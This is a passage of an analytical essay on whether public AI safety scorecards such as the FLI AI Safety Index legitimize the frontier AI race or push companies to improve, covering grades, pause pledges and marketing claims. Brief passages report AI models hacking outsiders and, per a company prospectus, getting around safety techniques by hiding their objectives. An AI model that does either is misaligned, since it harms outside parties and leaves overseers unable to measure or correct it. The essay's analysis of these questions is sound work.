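The commenter on AI Lab Watch would presumably say no, because better practices would not change the company's incentives. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that a company in the race has an extra duty to try to end it, so he would want to know whether the company was doing so. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause. As the Future of Life Institute points out, each made it conditional on many companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping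 at the same time under verifiable terms.

*Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* gives a more conditional answer. Its author would be less adversarial toward companies that took certain costly steps, and estimates how likely at least one frontier developer is to take each step within a year. The estimates include 40 percent for backing a law that the company had opposed and that goes against its commercial interests, and 1 percent for consistently supporting an American bill to pause AI development within three years, provided other countries agree. Plans and essays don't count among these steps, whereas FLI's existential safety grade depends heavily on plans.

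FLI would also have to answer no, given the Superintelligence Statement, an open letter it organized in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Straight As would satisfy neither condition, because seven reviewers are not a broad scientific consensus and none of FLI's 37 indicators measures whether the public wants superintelligence.

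Developers may also be unable to earn those As honestly. The Future of Life Institute's press release for the 2024 index included a warning that the current approach to AI may never support the necessary safety guarantees, "in which case it's really a dead end." If so, a rater with strict enough standards would fail every serious attempt, and the grades would be an argument for stopping.

I think the critics' best argument is that even a perfect company affects its rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three developers each have an independent 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A fourth company then enters with straight As and only a 1 percent chance.

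| Situation | Risk from each rival | Risk from the careful company | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | 3% | none | 8.7% |
| It enters, and rivals cut corners to keep up | 5% | 1% | 15.1% |
| It enters, and rivals copy its precautions | 2% | 1% | 6.8% |

The careful company deserves the same grades in the last two rows, but it nearly doubles the danger in one and reduces it in the other. Which row is closer to reality depends on whether careful companies make their rivals more careful, as the race-to-the-top theory holds, and straight As for one company would not show whether they do.

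### How raters can answer

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) can point out that it grades existential safety separately and that no company does well on it. No company scored above a D in this domain in the Summer 2025 edition, and one reviewer wrote that "none of the companies has anything like a coherent, actionable plan." The next edition called existential safety the industry's "core structural failure." In Summer 2026, six of the nine companies failed in this domain.

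Anthropic's weak existential safety grade also lowers its overall grade to a C+. If FLI had left that domain out, the company's average over the other five would have been about 2.9, enough for a B-. But averaging limits the effect, so even an F in existential safety would have left Anthropic in first place.

FLI also counts endorsement of the Superintelligence Statement as one of its indicators. It explains that an endorsement publicly commits people to restraint, especially when it comes from a company's leaders. The Future of Life Institute found the following signatures:

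| Company | Signatures FLI found |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 current staff, no corporate leaders |
| Google DeepMind | 5 current staff, no corporate leaders |
| OpenAI | 4 current staff, no corporate leaders |
| Z.ai | The chief executive, Peng Zhang |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None |

This shows that FLI does not treat the race as beyond question, but the indicator carries little weight. It is one of ten in the information sharing domain, which is one of six domains. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, the indicator would determine

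1/10 × 1/6 = 1/60

of the overall grade. Moving from an F to an A on it would add 4.0/60, or about 0.07 points. Reviewers may weight it more heavily, but Z.ai's results don't suggest that they did. Despite its chief executive's signature, the company got a D for information sharing, an F for existential safety and a D- overall. A signature is also weak evidence of restraint, since Z.ai continues to develop frontier models.

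FLI's campaigning is a better defense. When it released the Summer 2026 index, its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff," and three of its leaders later signed the MisAnthropic Statement against the company that their index ranks first. This answers any suspicion that FLI approves of the race, but it doesn't show how others use the grades, because a legislator can cite the ranking and ignore the campaign.

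The last reply is that without outside graders, companies would still grade themselves. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, one reader complained that the site gave OpenAI no credit for promising 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Someone replied that the promise covered only 20 percent of the computing power secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Since companies' use of computing power was growing exponentially, that might be quite little by 2027. Without someone checking, the promise would have sounded like a fifth of the company's effort.

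In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) defended a later version of the scorecard, calling its numbers "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute. This is a good reason to publish assessments of companies, but not necessarily to rank them. A rater could check every promise and report the failures without naming a winner. A rater who wants the race to stop could also give every company a failing grade and still rank them.

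### What would show that grades legitimize the race

If a legislator opposed limits on frontier AI because a company had ranked first, that would be direct evidence that grading legitimizes the race. The same would be true if an engineer who had ruled out the whole industry joined Anthropic because of its grade. An engineer who had already decided to work in the industry and used the index to choose Anthropic over OpenAI would not count. The legislator might have opposed the limits anyway and cited the ranking as an excuse, so the evidence would be stronger if the legislator had changed position after the index came out.

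Evidence against the charge would include legislators citing the low grades in support of a ban, or engineers turning down the top-ranked company because it got only a D+ for existential safety. Some news coverage already treats the index as an indictment. Kulp (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that the Winter 2025 report card wasn't one that companies would want to "stick on the fridge," and singled out the existential safety grades as perhaps the most glaring. Axios led its story on the next edition with the companies' retreat from their safety pledges. This coverage shows how journalists read the grades, but not how legislators or recruits do.

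Researchers could test the claim more directly by randomly dividing people into three groups and showing one group FLI's table, another the companies' own statements about safety, and the third nothing. They would then ask everyone whether governments should prohibit superintelligence. If support for a prohibition were lower among people who saw the table than among those who saw nothing, grading would have made the race more acceptable. But if support were lower still among people who saw the companies' statements, the scorecard might still be worth publishing, because most of the public will see those statements whether or not it is published.

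## The view that public grades push developers to improve

Defenders of public grades rely on the theory of a "race to the top," in which a visibly more careful company or a public ranking leads rivals to raise their safety standards. A careful new competitor makes the AI industry safer only if its rivals copy its precautions instead of cutting corners to keep up, and defenders think publishing the comparison makes copying more likely.

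Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), has said that its AI Safety Index is meant to give companies incentives, not to shame them. He hopes executives will treat it the way universities treat the *U.S. News* rankings, which they may resent but still try to climb. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped grade the first edition, commented in the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* that such evaluations can "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches."

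### How a grade could change a company

The fullest argument for grading is in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, where Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose grading companies' safety frameworks from A to F. They argue that graders may find gaps the company missed, and that grading could give regulators practice at judging frameworks, which they may one day have to do. They add that most people can't assess the frameworks themselves, and that a company may exaggerate how good its own is.

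Alaga and colleagues' remaining reason is that grades could encourage a race to the top. Many AI companies want people to see them as responsible, so a poor grade, or the wish to be "best in class," might lead them to improve. Alaga and colleagues expect this to work best if the grades are public and people see the grading as legitimate.

Several things have to go right along the way:

1. The rater compares practices that outsiders could not easily compare for themselves.
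2. People whose opinion matters to the company, such as customers or job applicants, hear the result.
3. The company expects a better grade to bring in more than the improvement costs.
4. Its rivals notice the gain and follow.

Mistral, which came last in the Summer 2026 edition, already disputes the legitimacy of the grades. It told Axios that FLI's approach penalizes developers who release their models openly, because their customers choose and build the safety controls. A company that thinks the grading method is wrong has little reason to try to improve its grade unless its customers trust the grades.

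Grades may also help a developer's own staff push for improvement. A safety team that wants money for better testing can tell executives that the company is about to come fourth. Tegmark told Axios that FLI's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions." His claim is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and he has an obvious interest in its being true.

### Why the theory needs a winner

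Suppose a safeguard costs a company *c*, and the company would gain *v* if all its potential customers learned that it had become safer than its rivals. If only a share *p* of them find out, and the gain is proportional to that share, the safeguard pays for itself when

*p* × *v* > *c*.

An improvement that costs a developer $50 million and could gain it $200 million is profitable only if more than a quarter of customers hear about it. Very few customers read FLI's reports, so most would have to learn of it from a headline, an advertisement or a salesperson.

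Defenders of public grades see the publicity that critics call safety-washing as the reward that motivates developers to improve. A defender can agree that a C+ is mediocre and still want Anthropic to mention it to every customer, because OpenAI's customers then learn that they can ask about safety. If critics shamed every company out of citing its results, the grades would put much less pressure on developers.

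The incentive to improve depends on whether a company advertises its rank or its grade. Anthropic finished 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI in Summer 2026. If customers reward only rank, Anthropic could let its score slip by 0.37 points and lose nothing, and Meta, 0.69 points behind Google DeepMind, would have little reason to make a small improvement. A reward tied to the grade would give both companies a reason to improve, however far they were from their neighbors in the table. Defenders of public grades therefore have reason to object to a press release that gives the rank and omits the grade, even if it misleads nobody, because it would weaken the incentive.

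### Amodei's exchange with Calvin

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the race to the top at length in October 2026, in a reply on X to Nathan Calvin. Calvin is chief strategy officer at Encode, an advocacy group whose founder, Sneha Revanur, sits on FLI's review panel. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after Anthropic responded to the backlash over its leaked draft bill, Calvin wrote on 19 October that the company was still not engaging with "the heart" of the issue.

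Calvin supported this with nine complaints, which Mowshowitz lists. Four concern how fast Anthropic is building: its own chip-design team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. Two concern its safety policies. Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and wrote a second, weaker framework with no binding rules for models used inside the company. The last three are a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration after Claude had hacked outsiders, the comment that "you can't do safety from second place," and the draft bill.

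Amodei replied two days later that most of this follows from a strategy Anthropic has held for years. He said that by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry." He answered the complaints about speed by adding that the strategy works far better when the company using it is at the frontier. He called the first four items ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three better.

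He then gave his own list of nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They include:

- helping to pass SB 53, California's AI safety law, and arguing for a stronger version than the one that passed
- making its Mythos-class models generally available only in June, though it had them in February, so that it could first strengthen the safeguards against hacking
- keeping strict limits on answers about biology, which rivals sometimes use as a selling point against Claude
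- refusing to sell to companies under Chinese government control
- clashing with the Pentagon over military use of its models

Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic's hand.

The list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but it is much weaker evidence for the theory, which is about how rivals respond. SB 53 changed rivals' duties through the law, which would bind them whatever they thought of Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI stopped supporting export controls, another item on the list, while Anthropic kept supporting them. If competitors win customers by pointing out how strict Claude is about biology, Anthropic is losing business because of the precaution. Constantin reports that by October Anthropic itself said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly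 matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Holding Mythos back gave defenders some extra months, but it did not stop another developer from reaching almost the same capability.

The best example for Amodei's theory is the spread of safety frameworks, which is older and isn't on the list. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and said when introducing it that it wanted a form of risk governance that was "exportable." Alaga and colleagues record that OpenAI published its own framework three months later and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, another 13 companies promised to write one by February 2025. Within a year, a practice at one company had become a common promise, though Anthropic was not solely responsible, since the evaluation group METR did a lot to popularize the idea.

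*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), supports part of this view. It calls Anthropic's approach deeply flawed but grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

FLI's grades cannot have caused any of this spread, because FLI did not publish its first index until December 2024. A reader can believe that careful companies set an example for others and still doubt that scorecards add anything.

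### The scores over 19 months

Six companies have appeared in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. Their overall scores in three of the four editions are as follows.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.53 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.96 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.46 |
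| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.67 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.88 | −0.23 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.63 | +0.38 |

Four of the six companies improved, and OpenAI gained almost a full letter grade. A defender of this view could reasonably cite OpenAI as an example. It declined to take part in the first edition and finished behind Google DeepMind. By the next summer it had answered FLI's survey, published its whistleblowing policy and moved into second place.

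But most of the average gain came between the first two editions, when FLI also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and rewrote many of them. Over the following year, with more stable indicators, the average rose by only 0.06 points. It's hard to say how much of the earlier gain reflects better practice rather than the change in indicators.

The gains are also uneven. The three leaders' average rose from 1.67 to 2.32, while the average of the other three went from 0.84 to 0.95, and Meta accounts for all of that increase. If grades create pressure, the companies that already had a reputation for safety seem to feel it most. In Scripps News' *AI safety report warns industry is structurally unprepared for rising risks*, Sabina Nong, who works on the index at FLI, described a "great division" between the top tier and the rest, but also saw more companies adopting state-of-the-art practices.

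Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta would have placed fourth in the summer edition even if its score had not changed. Its winter score was between the 0.98 of last-placed Alibaba Cloud and the 1.12 of Z.ai, which was one place above it, and every company below Meta in the summer scored 0.88 or less.

The developer's score improved by at least 0.2 points. The Future of Life Institute credits the developer with a more detailed safety framework, more testing, and rewards for people who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Reviewers also noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI shifted after a leadership reshuffle, which could explain the improvement even if the grade had no effect.

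xAI lost at least 0.47 points over the same months. It had received three public grades by then, none higher than a D, and they evidently didn't stop the decline. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its testing and cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

### Who answers the survey

Tegmark points mainly to participation as evidence. He told Axios that there was little interest in FLI's survey at first, but that more than half the companies answered the latest one, which he said "shows that they care."

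In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI answered FLI's questions properly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta referred FLI to their existing publications. Three of seven companies responded in Summer 2025, and *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported on an edition for which five of eight did. In Summer 2026 five of nine responded, and xAI was missing for the first time.

The share of companies taking part rose from a third to well over half, then dipped slightly. Part of the rise may be due to the survey getting shorter, from 85 questions in the first one to 35 in the latest. FLI also rewards participation. In 2024 it lowered a company's transparency grade by one step for not engaging, which works out at about 0.05 points overall. A penalty that small would hardly sway a company that cared only about its score, so those that joined later probably had other reasons, such as not wanting to be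 on a published list of companies that refused.

### What companies did when FLI asked

In July 2025, the second edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index listed changes that would raise each company's score with "relatively modest effort." These requests are a better test than the overall scores of whether grades push developers to improve, because they name a specific practice before the company has adopted it. The fourth edition shows what the companies had done a year later.

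| Request in July 2025 | Companies asked | Position in Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic has done so |
| Publish a safety framework | Zhipu AI, DeepSeek | Neither has |
| Publish a first concrete plan for controlling superhuman AI | All seven | Reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the three leaders |

Anthropic already ranked first and presumably had a whistleblowing policy to publish. Google DeepMind and Meta partly complied by giving details to FLI or publishing related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Companies responded least to the request that would have been hardest to meet and that matters most for catastrophic risk.

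OpenAI's whistleblowing policy was public before any of this. According to FLI, OpenAI published it only after journalists revealed that it contained very restrictive clauses against criticizing the company, so news coverage of one company's conduct was at least as effective as a grade in getting a policy published.

Safety frameworks became more common, but the timing suggests that companies were keeping a promise made at Seoul rather than responding to their grades. Three of the six graded companies had a framework in December 2024. Meta and xAI had joined them by July 2025, although xAI's was still a draft, and no other graded company has published one since. All six had promised at Seoul to write a framework by February 2025, which falls between the two editions. Zhipu AI made the same promise and got an F for safety frameworks in the July 2025 edition, but it still has none.

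A leading developer can also drop a good practice. In Summer 2025, FLI praised Anthropic for running the only human uplift trials on biological risks. A race to the top should have led its rivals to run such trials too. A year later, FLI found none for any of the nine flagship models, including Anthropic's.

### The retreat from pausing

The strongest evidence against the theory concerns pause commitments, in which a developer pledges to stop training or release if a model reaches a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. Alaga and colleagues describe such a threshold as a "red line" after which the developer must work out how to make the system safe before going further. The companies' promises at Seoul included conditions for pausing.

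According to the Future of Life Institute, the four highest-ranked companies in the index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all weakened or voided these pledges by Summer 2026. OpenAI's policy now lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and Google DeepMind dropped its pause provision over successive versions.

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, with version 3.0. According to Calvin, Anthropic had previously committed to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance that the risks were under control, whatever anyone else did. FLI's reviewers found that the new policy only requires Anthropic to *consider* a pause, and even that depends on its competitors. Other parts of the policy remained demanding by the industry's standards, including detailed definitions and risk tiers, an executive responsible for carrying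 it out, outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures, and outside reviews of its risk reports.

Amodei told Calvin the reason was flexibility, but the rest of his reply suggests a deeper one. If careful companies can influence the industry only from the frontier, a company that stops alone loses both its lead and its influence, because its competitors continue and no longer have to copy it. The race-to-the-top theory therefore contains an argument against stopping alone, the precaution that would set a developer back the most, and favors safeguards that let a company stay in front.

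Defenders can also say that the old pledge was never credible. If Anthropic would not have stopped while its rivals raced ahead, dropping the promise made its policy more honest, and a conditional pledge could still help if all the leading companies agreed to stop together. But if four companies each promise to pause if the other three do, they can all keep their word without any of them pausing. Someone has to pause first or arrange for all four to pause at once. A trusted rater could help by confirming which companies were ready to stop, but FLI can't verify what happens inside them.

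FLI's panel rejects the conditional version and wants the pause to be a "genuine and unilateral red line." One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board," and the panel concluded that companies' conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom. On this account, companies do imitate each other, as the theory predicts, but they copy weaker promises as easily as stronger ones. FLI's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the change. The company's current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, around the time the index came out.

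### How Anthropic kept its C+

Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ after it weakened its safety policy, and its grade for safety frameworks, the domain that covers that policy, rose from C+ to B-. One would expect weakening a policy to lower a company's grade on a scorecard meant to reward restraint.

Arithmetic explains much of the steady overall grade. Safety frameworks make up one sixth of the total. If the reviewers had been furious and marked Anthropic down in that domain from a B- (2.7 points) to a D (1.0), the overall score would have become

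2.66 − (2.7 − 1.0)/6 ≈ 2.38,

which is still a C+ and still first place. A single angry reviewer counts for even less. If five people graded the domain and one of them took off a full letter grade, the domain score would fall by 0.2 and the overall score by about 0.03.

That doesn't explain why the domain grade went up. Reviewers choose how to weigh the evidence, and they may have rewarded the policy's detail, since they judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the five that graded companies have published. A change in the index may also have helped. In 2024, "conditional pauses" was one of eight indicators for safety frameworks. FLI has since replaced the eight with four broader ones, on identifying, analyzing, treating and governing risk, so a company that gives up its pause pledge no longer fails a separate indicator for it. Reviewers could still take the pledge into account,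 and some plainly did.

Under the rubric by Alaga and colleagues, which FLI does not use, a company might even earn points for weakening its commitments. The rubric grades whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, but also how easy the commitments are to meet. Replacing a hard promise with an easy one lowers the first grade and raises the second. All the criteria have equal weight, so the two changes could cancel out.

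Defenders can still fairly reply that the index made the retreat widely known. Axios put the retreat in its headline and the C+ in the body of the story. If bad publicity drives improvement, the written findings may prompt changes that the grade can't. But a customer who sees only the grade would conclude that nothing had changed at Anthropic between December and July.

### Stanford's transparency scores

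Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is older than FLI's index and has had three editions. Its average score rose sharply and then fell back.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | First edition, based on public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same 100 indicators, but companies submitted their own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 | Revised indicators, and several newly graded companies |

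The 21-point rise in scores in 2024 is probably the clearest case of a scorecard changing what AI companies do. During the grading, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators, which accounts for most of the rise. They probably would not have released it then if nobody had been grading them.

The fall in the average score in 2025 is harder to interpret because Stanford added indicators on subjects such as how companies acquire data and monitor use, and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A harder test and lower-scoring newcomers would reduce the average even if every company had stayed as open as before. Either way, the average did not keep rising after the gains of 2024. IBM's score of 95 also shows that one company can score very high while the average is low.

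### Other explanations for the improvements

New laws arrived during the same period. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers, and the European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models. FLI itself links the companies' fuller frameworks to approaching American and European compliance deadlines. A company that published more in early 2026 might have done so to comply with these laws rather than to improve its grade.

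The usual way to separate such causes is to compare graded companies with similar ungraded ones, but FLI grades nearly every leading developer. A rough substitute could be to compare the companies that made the Seoul promise, because many of them have never appeared in the index. If the graded ones kept their promise more often, or wrote better frameworks, that would count in favor of grading, although they are also larger and more closely watched. A grade isn't necessary for a company to publish a framework, since Magic, a small AI developer that FLI hasn't graded, published one in July 2024, before FLI had graded anyone.

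People who argue for a race to the top no longer rely on it alone. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark said of the Summer 2025 results that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that the only solution is binding standards like those for medicine and aircraft. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it, and proposes principles for legislation. On this view, grades could still help by showing legislators which practices at least one company has found practical.

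Even where grading did change companies' behavior, it usually changed what they disclosed. Published policies are valuable because outsiders can hold a company to them, but writing one is easier than making AI safer. FLI's reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticizing it. They found a similar mismatch between policy and track record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. An employee at these companies who read only the policy would have expected a complaint to be handled better than the track record suggested.

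## Who has cited safety rankings, and as proof of what

No frontier developer is known to have advertised its place in the Future of Life Institute's index, so critics who say that developers pass off a C+ as proof of safety can't point to a known advertisement as evidence. Anthropic has come first in all four editions, but when it defends its safety in public, it cites its own tests and policies, and on the cover of its share prospectus it cites its legal structure. A salesperson or recruiter could still mention the ranking in private, which would leave no public record.

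IBM, which FLI doesn't grade, tells customers on a sales page about trust, safety and security that Stanford ranked it first for transparency in December 2025. Most other documented uses of rankings come from people who advise businesses on which AI to buy, and two of them warn that even FLI's best grade is only a C+.

### IBM and the transparency index

IBM sells its Granite language models mainly to businesses and has cited Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index in its marketing for about two years. IBM mentioned the index on a product page from the time of the Granite 3.0 models and in a sponsored GovTech article for people who run government technology, *IBM’s Granite Model is One of the Most Transparent LLMs*. *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, by IBM managers Gauthier and Leist, also mentioned it when an outside auditor certified how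 the company manages Granite.

After the December 2025 edition came out, IBM announced the result on the IBM Research website. IBM Research then published a long article about it, *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, and IBM included the result on a sales page, *Granite trust, safety and security*.

When a company cites a safety ranking, it matters whether it gives its score and what it wants the ranking to prove. The company may be comparing itself with others ("we disclose more than our rivals") or claiming to be good enough ("you can rely on us for your most important work").

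| Where IBM cited the index | Edition | Wording | Score next to the rank? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM product page | 2024 | "Ranked top 5" | Not in the heading | Granite's reputation |
| GovTech article | 2024 | "a perfect 100% in several categories" | Category scores | Transparency, as a way to make AI safe and fair |
| Gauthier and Leist | 2024 | "a top five rank" | No | Confidence in Granite for "critical workloads" |
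| IBM Research headline | 2025 | "the world's most transparent model" | No | Transparency |
| IBM Research article | 2025 | "the highest-ever mark" | Yes, 95% | Leadership in "responsible AI" |
| IBM sales page | 2025 | "the top ranking" | No | "Industry-leading transparency" |

The claims based on the 2024 edition are more questionable. IBM scored 64 out of 100 that year, according to Nemko Digital's *The transparency divergence in AI*, and the average was 58, so being in the "top five" meant scoring six points above average. Gauthier and Leist also wrote that Granite outperformed "nearly all major model developers," although as many as four of the 14 graded companies may have done better. The GovTech article led with the categories in which IBM got full marks, but IBM must have done much worse in others to score 64 overall.

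So IBM did with a 64 roughly what critics fear a developer will do with a C+.

IBM scored 95 in Stanford's 2025 ranking, 23 points ahead of the next company. xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, each scored 14. IBM's sales page omits the score, which if anything undersells the result. "The world's most transparent model" still overstates it, because Stanford graded only 13 companies.

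On its sales page, IBM is fairly careful to keep transparency separate from safety. It puts the transparency ranking under the heading "Built in the open" and supports its safety claims with other evidence, such as benchmark results and a set of guardrail models that screen prompts and responses for harmful content. A hurried buyer might still take the ranking as evidence of safety, since the page is about trust, safety and security.

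In the long article, IBM Research goes further, counting the score among the "credentials to back up the sales pitch" and assuring readers that businesses can depend on Granite "whatever their business needs." The article also describes safety-relevant practices, such as how IBM vets its training data and teaches the model to handle sensitive questions. But Stanford graded how much IBM disclosed about practices like these and did not test whether Granite is dependable.

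Gauthier and Leist come closest to offering a rank as proof of adequacy. They write that openness, transparency and certified governance together give businesses "greater confidence in adopting Granite for their most critical workloads," and they include finance and healthcare among the relevant fields. The certificate covers IBM's policies and safeguards for managing AI. A hospital would also need to know how often Granite makes mistakes with that hospital's patient records, which neither the certificate nor the rank measures.

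In IBM's defense, transparency does give customers some reason for confidence, since a bank's risk team can check a well-documented model more thoroughly than a poorly documented one. "Greater confidence" is also a modest phrase. But Ren and colleagues ask whether the evidence supports the claim of safety, and by that standard I would call the post a mild case of safety-washing, because IBM would have had the same rank even if Granite were badly suited to critical work.

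IBM's campaign is also what defenders of public grades hope to see. The company raised its score by 31 points between the two editions, although Stanford had revised the indicators, and advertised the result almost immediately. Nemko Digital, which advises businesses, then repeated the message to potential customers, describing transparency as IBM's unique selling point and calling the company a "compelling alternative to the major AI labs."

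According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 30 percent of the companies Stanford contacted agreed to submit a transparency report in 2025, down from 74 percent the year before. Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own reports in 2024, but Stanford's team had to draft the initial versions for them in 2025. The companies that declined did so before IBM's score of 95 was public, so only the next edition can show whether IBM's publicity draws them back.

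### Anthropic's comparisons without a rater

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, FLI's latest ranking was about two months old. The company's spokesperson did not cite it when claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and named no one who had compared companies' safeguards. City AM reports that the company pointed to its testing for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the newspaper describes as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. FLI's reviewers had read the same policy a few months earlier and found that it only required Anthropic to consider a pause.

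An unsourced comparison is harder to check than a citation. If the spokesperson had said that FLI ranked Anthropic first, any reader could have looked up the index and found that its grade was a C+. "Some of the strongest" specifies no criteria or competitors, and a company in third place could say it too. FLI's grades do support this limited claim, since Anthropic had the best mark for safety frameworks. People who worry about safety-washing might therefore prefer that companies cite their ranks openly, because companies would otherwise probably make vaguer claims that nobody can look up.

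City AM's article includes both a spokesperson's claim that Anthropic compares well with its rivals and a senior Anthropic researcher's estimate of the absolute risk from AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed Coxon's warning and put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that current models pose little risk and that the concern is superintelligence.

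Anthropic made other safety claims around its share offering in November. Nolan quotes Daniela Amodei praising the company's "safety-first" culture and a spokesperson describing the "race to the top" it hopes for, but neither names a rater in the quoted remarks. The spokesperson's omission is a little odd, because a race to be safer requires someone to compare the companies, and FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch had all ranked Anthropic first.

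Anthropic seems reluctant to quote its FLI result, although it answered the questionnaire for the Winter 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025). In that questionnaire, FLI invites each company to "showcase additional information" about its practices.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a prospectus describing the business and its risks. Anthropic filed one with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. It had an obvious reason to cite a favorable safety ranking there, because it was asking investors to believe that it could build a dangerous technology responsibly.

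Anthropic supports its safety claim on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) by citing its own legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against a stated public purpose. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic names no rater on the cover. It may name one in the other 300 or so pages, but a company that wanted investors to know it ranked first for safety would be unlikely to mention it only there.

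FLI's nearest equivalent to this argument is the B it gave Anthropic for governance, where the company had its largest lead over OpenAI. By November, an investor relying on that grade would have been relying on an outdated judgment, because the share offering changed who controls Anthropic. Under the prospectus, a company owned by the seven founders receives one special share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, though not on the directors whom the trust elects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

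The rest of the prospectus undermines confidence in Anthropic's safety more than any scorecard has. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company devotes about 94 pages to risks. Anthropic warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." It also doubts that the entire insurance industry could cover the damage from a catastrophic accident.

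Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result." FLI's reviewers base their grades largely on what companies publish about their own models. If Anthropic gets worse at detecting misbehavior, reviewers who rely on its reports will probably get worse at it too, and the company's grade might not change.

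Nolan calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats misbehaving models as a fairly ordinary problem and plays down the danger "quite a lot." They can both be right, because Nolan compares the document with other prospectuses and Mowshowitz compares it with how dangerous the technology is. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, and by that standard even an unusually frank prospectus may understate the danger.

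Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Boasting about safety rankings would fit the aim of claiming a grand mission better than the aim of sounding normal.

The law gave Anthropic another reason for restraint. In the United States, a company can be liable for a prospectus that leaves out an important fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. Writing "Independent experts rank us first for safety" would be risky unless the prospectus also mentioned the C+ and FLI's verdict that even the leaders are far from adequate. The cover carries a notice that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the prospectus, and that it is a crime to say otherwise. An ordinary sales page has no such notice, so the absence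 of a safety-ranking claim from the prospectus is weak evidence about what Anthropic would say elsewhere.

### Advice to business customers

Two published guides to FLI's Summer 2026 results, both written for business customers, mention the C+ grade near the beginning.

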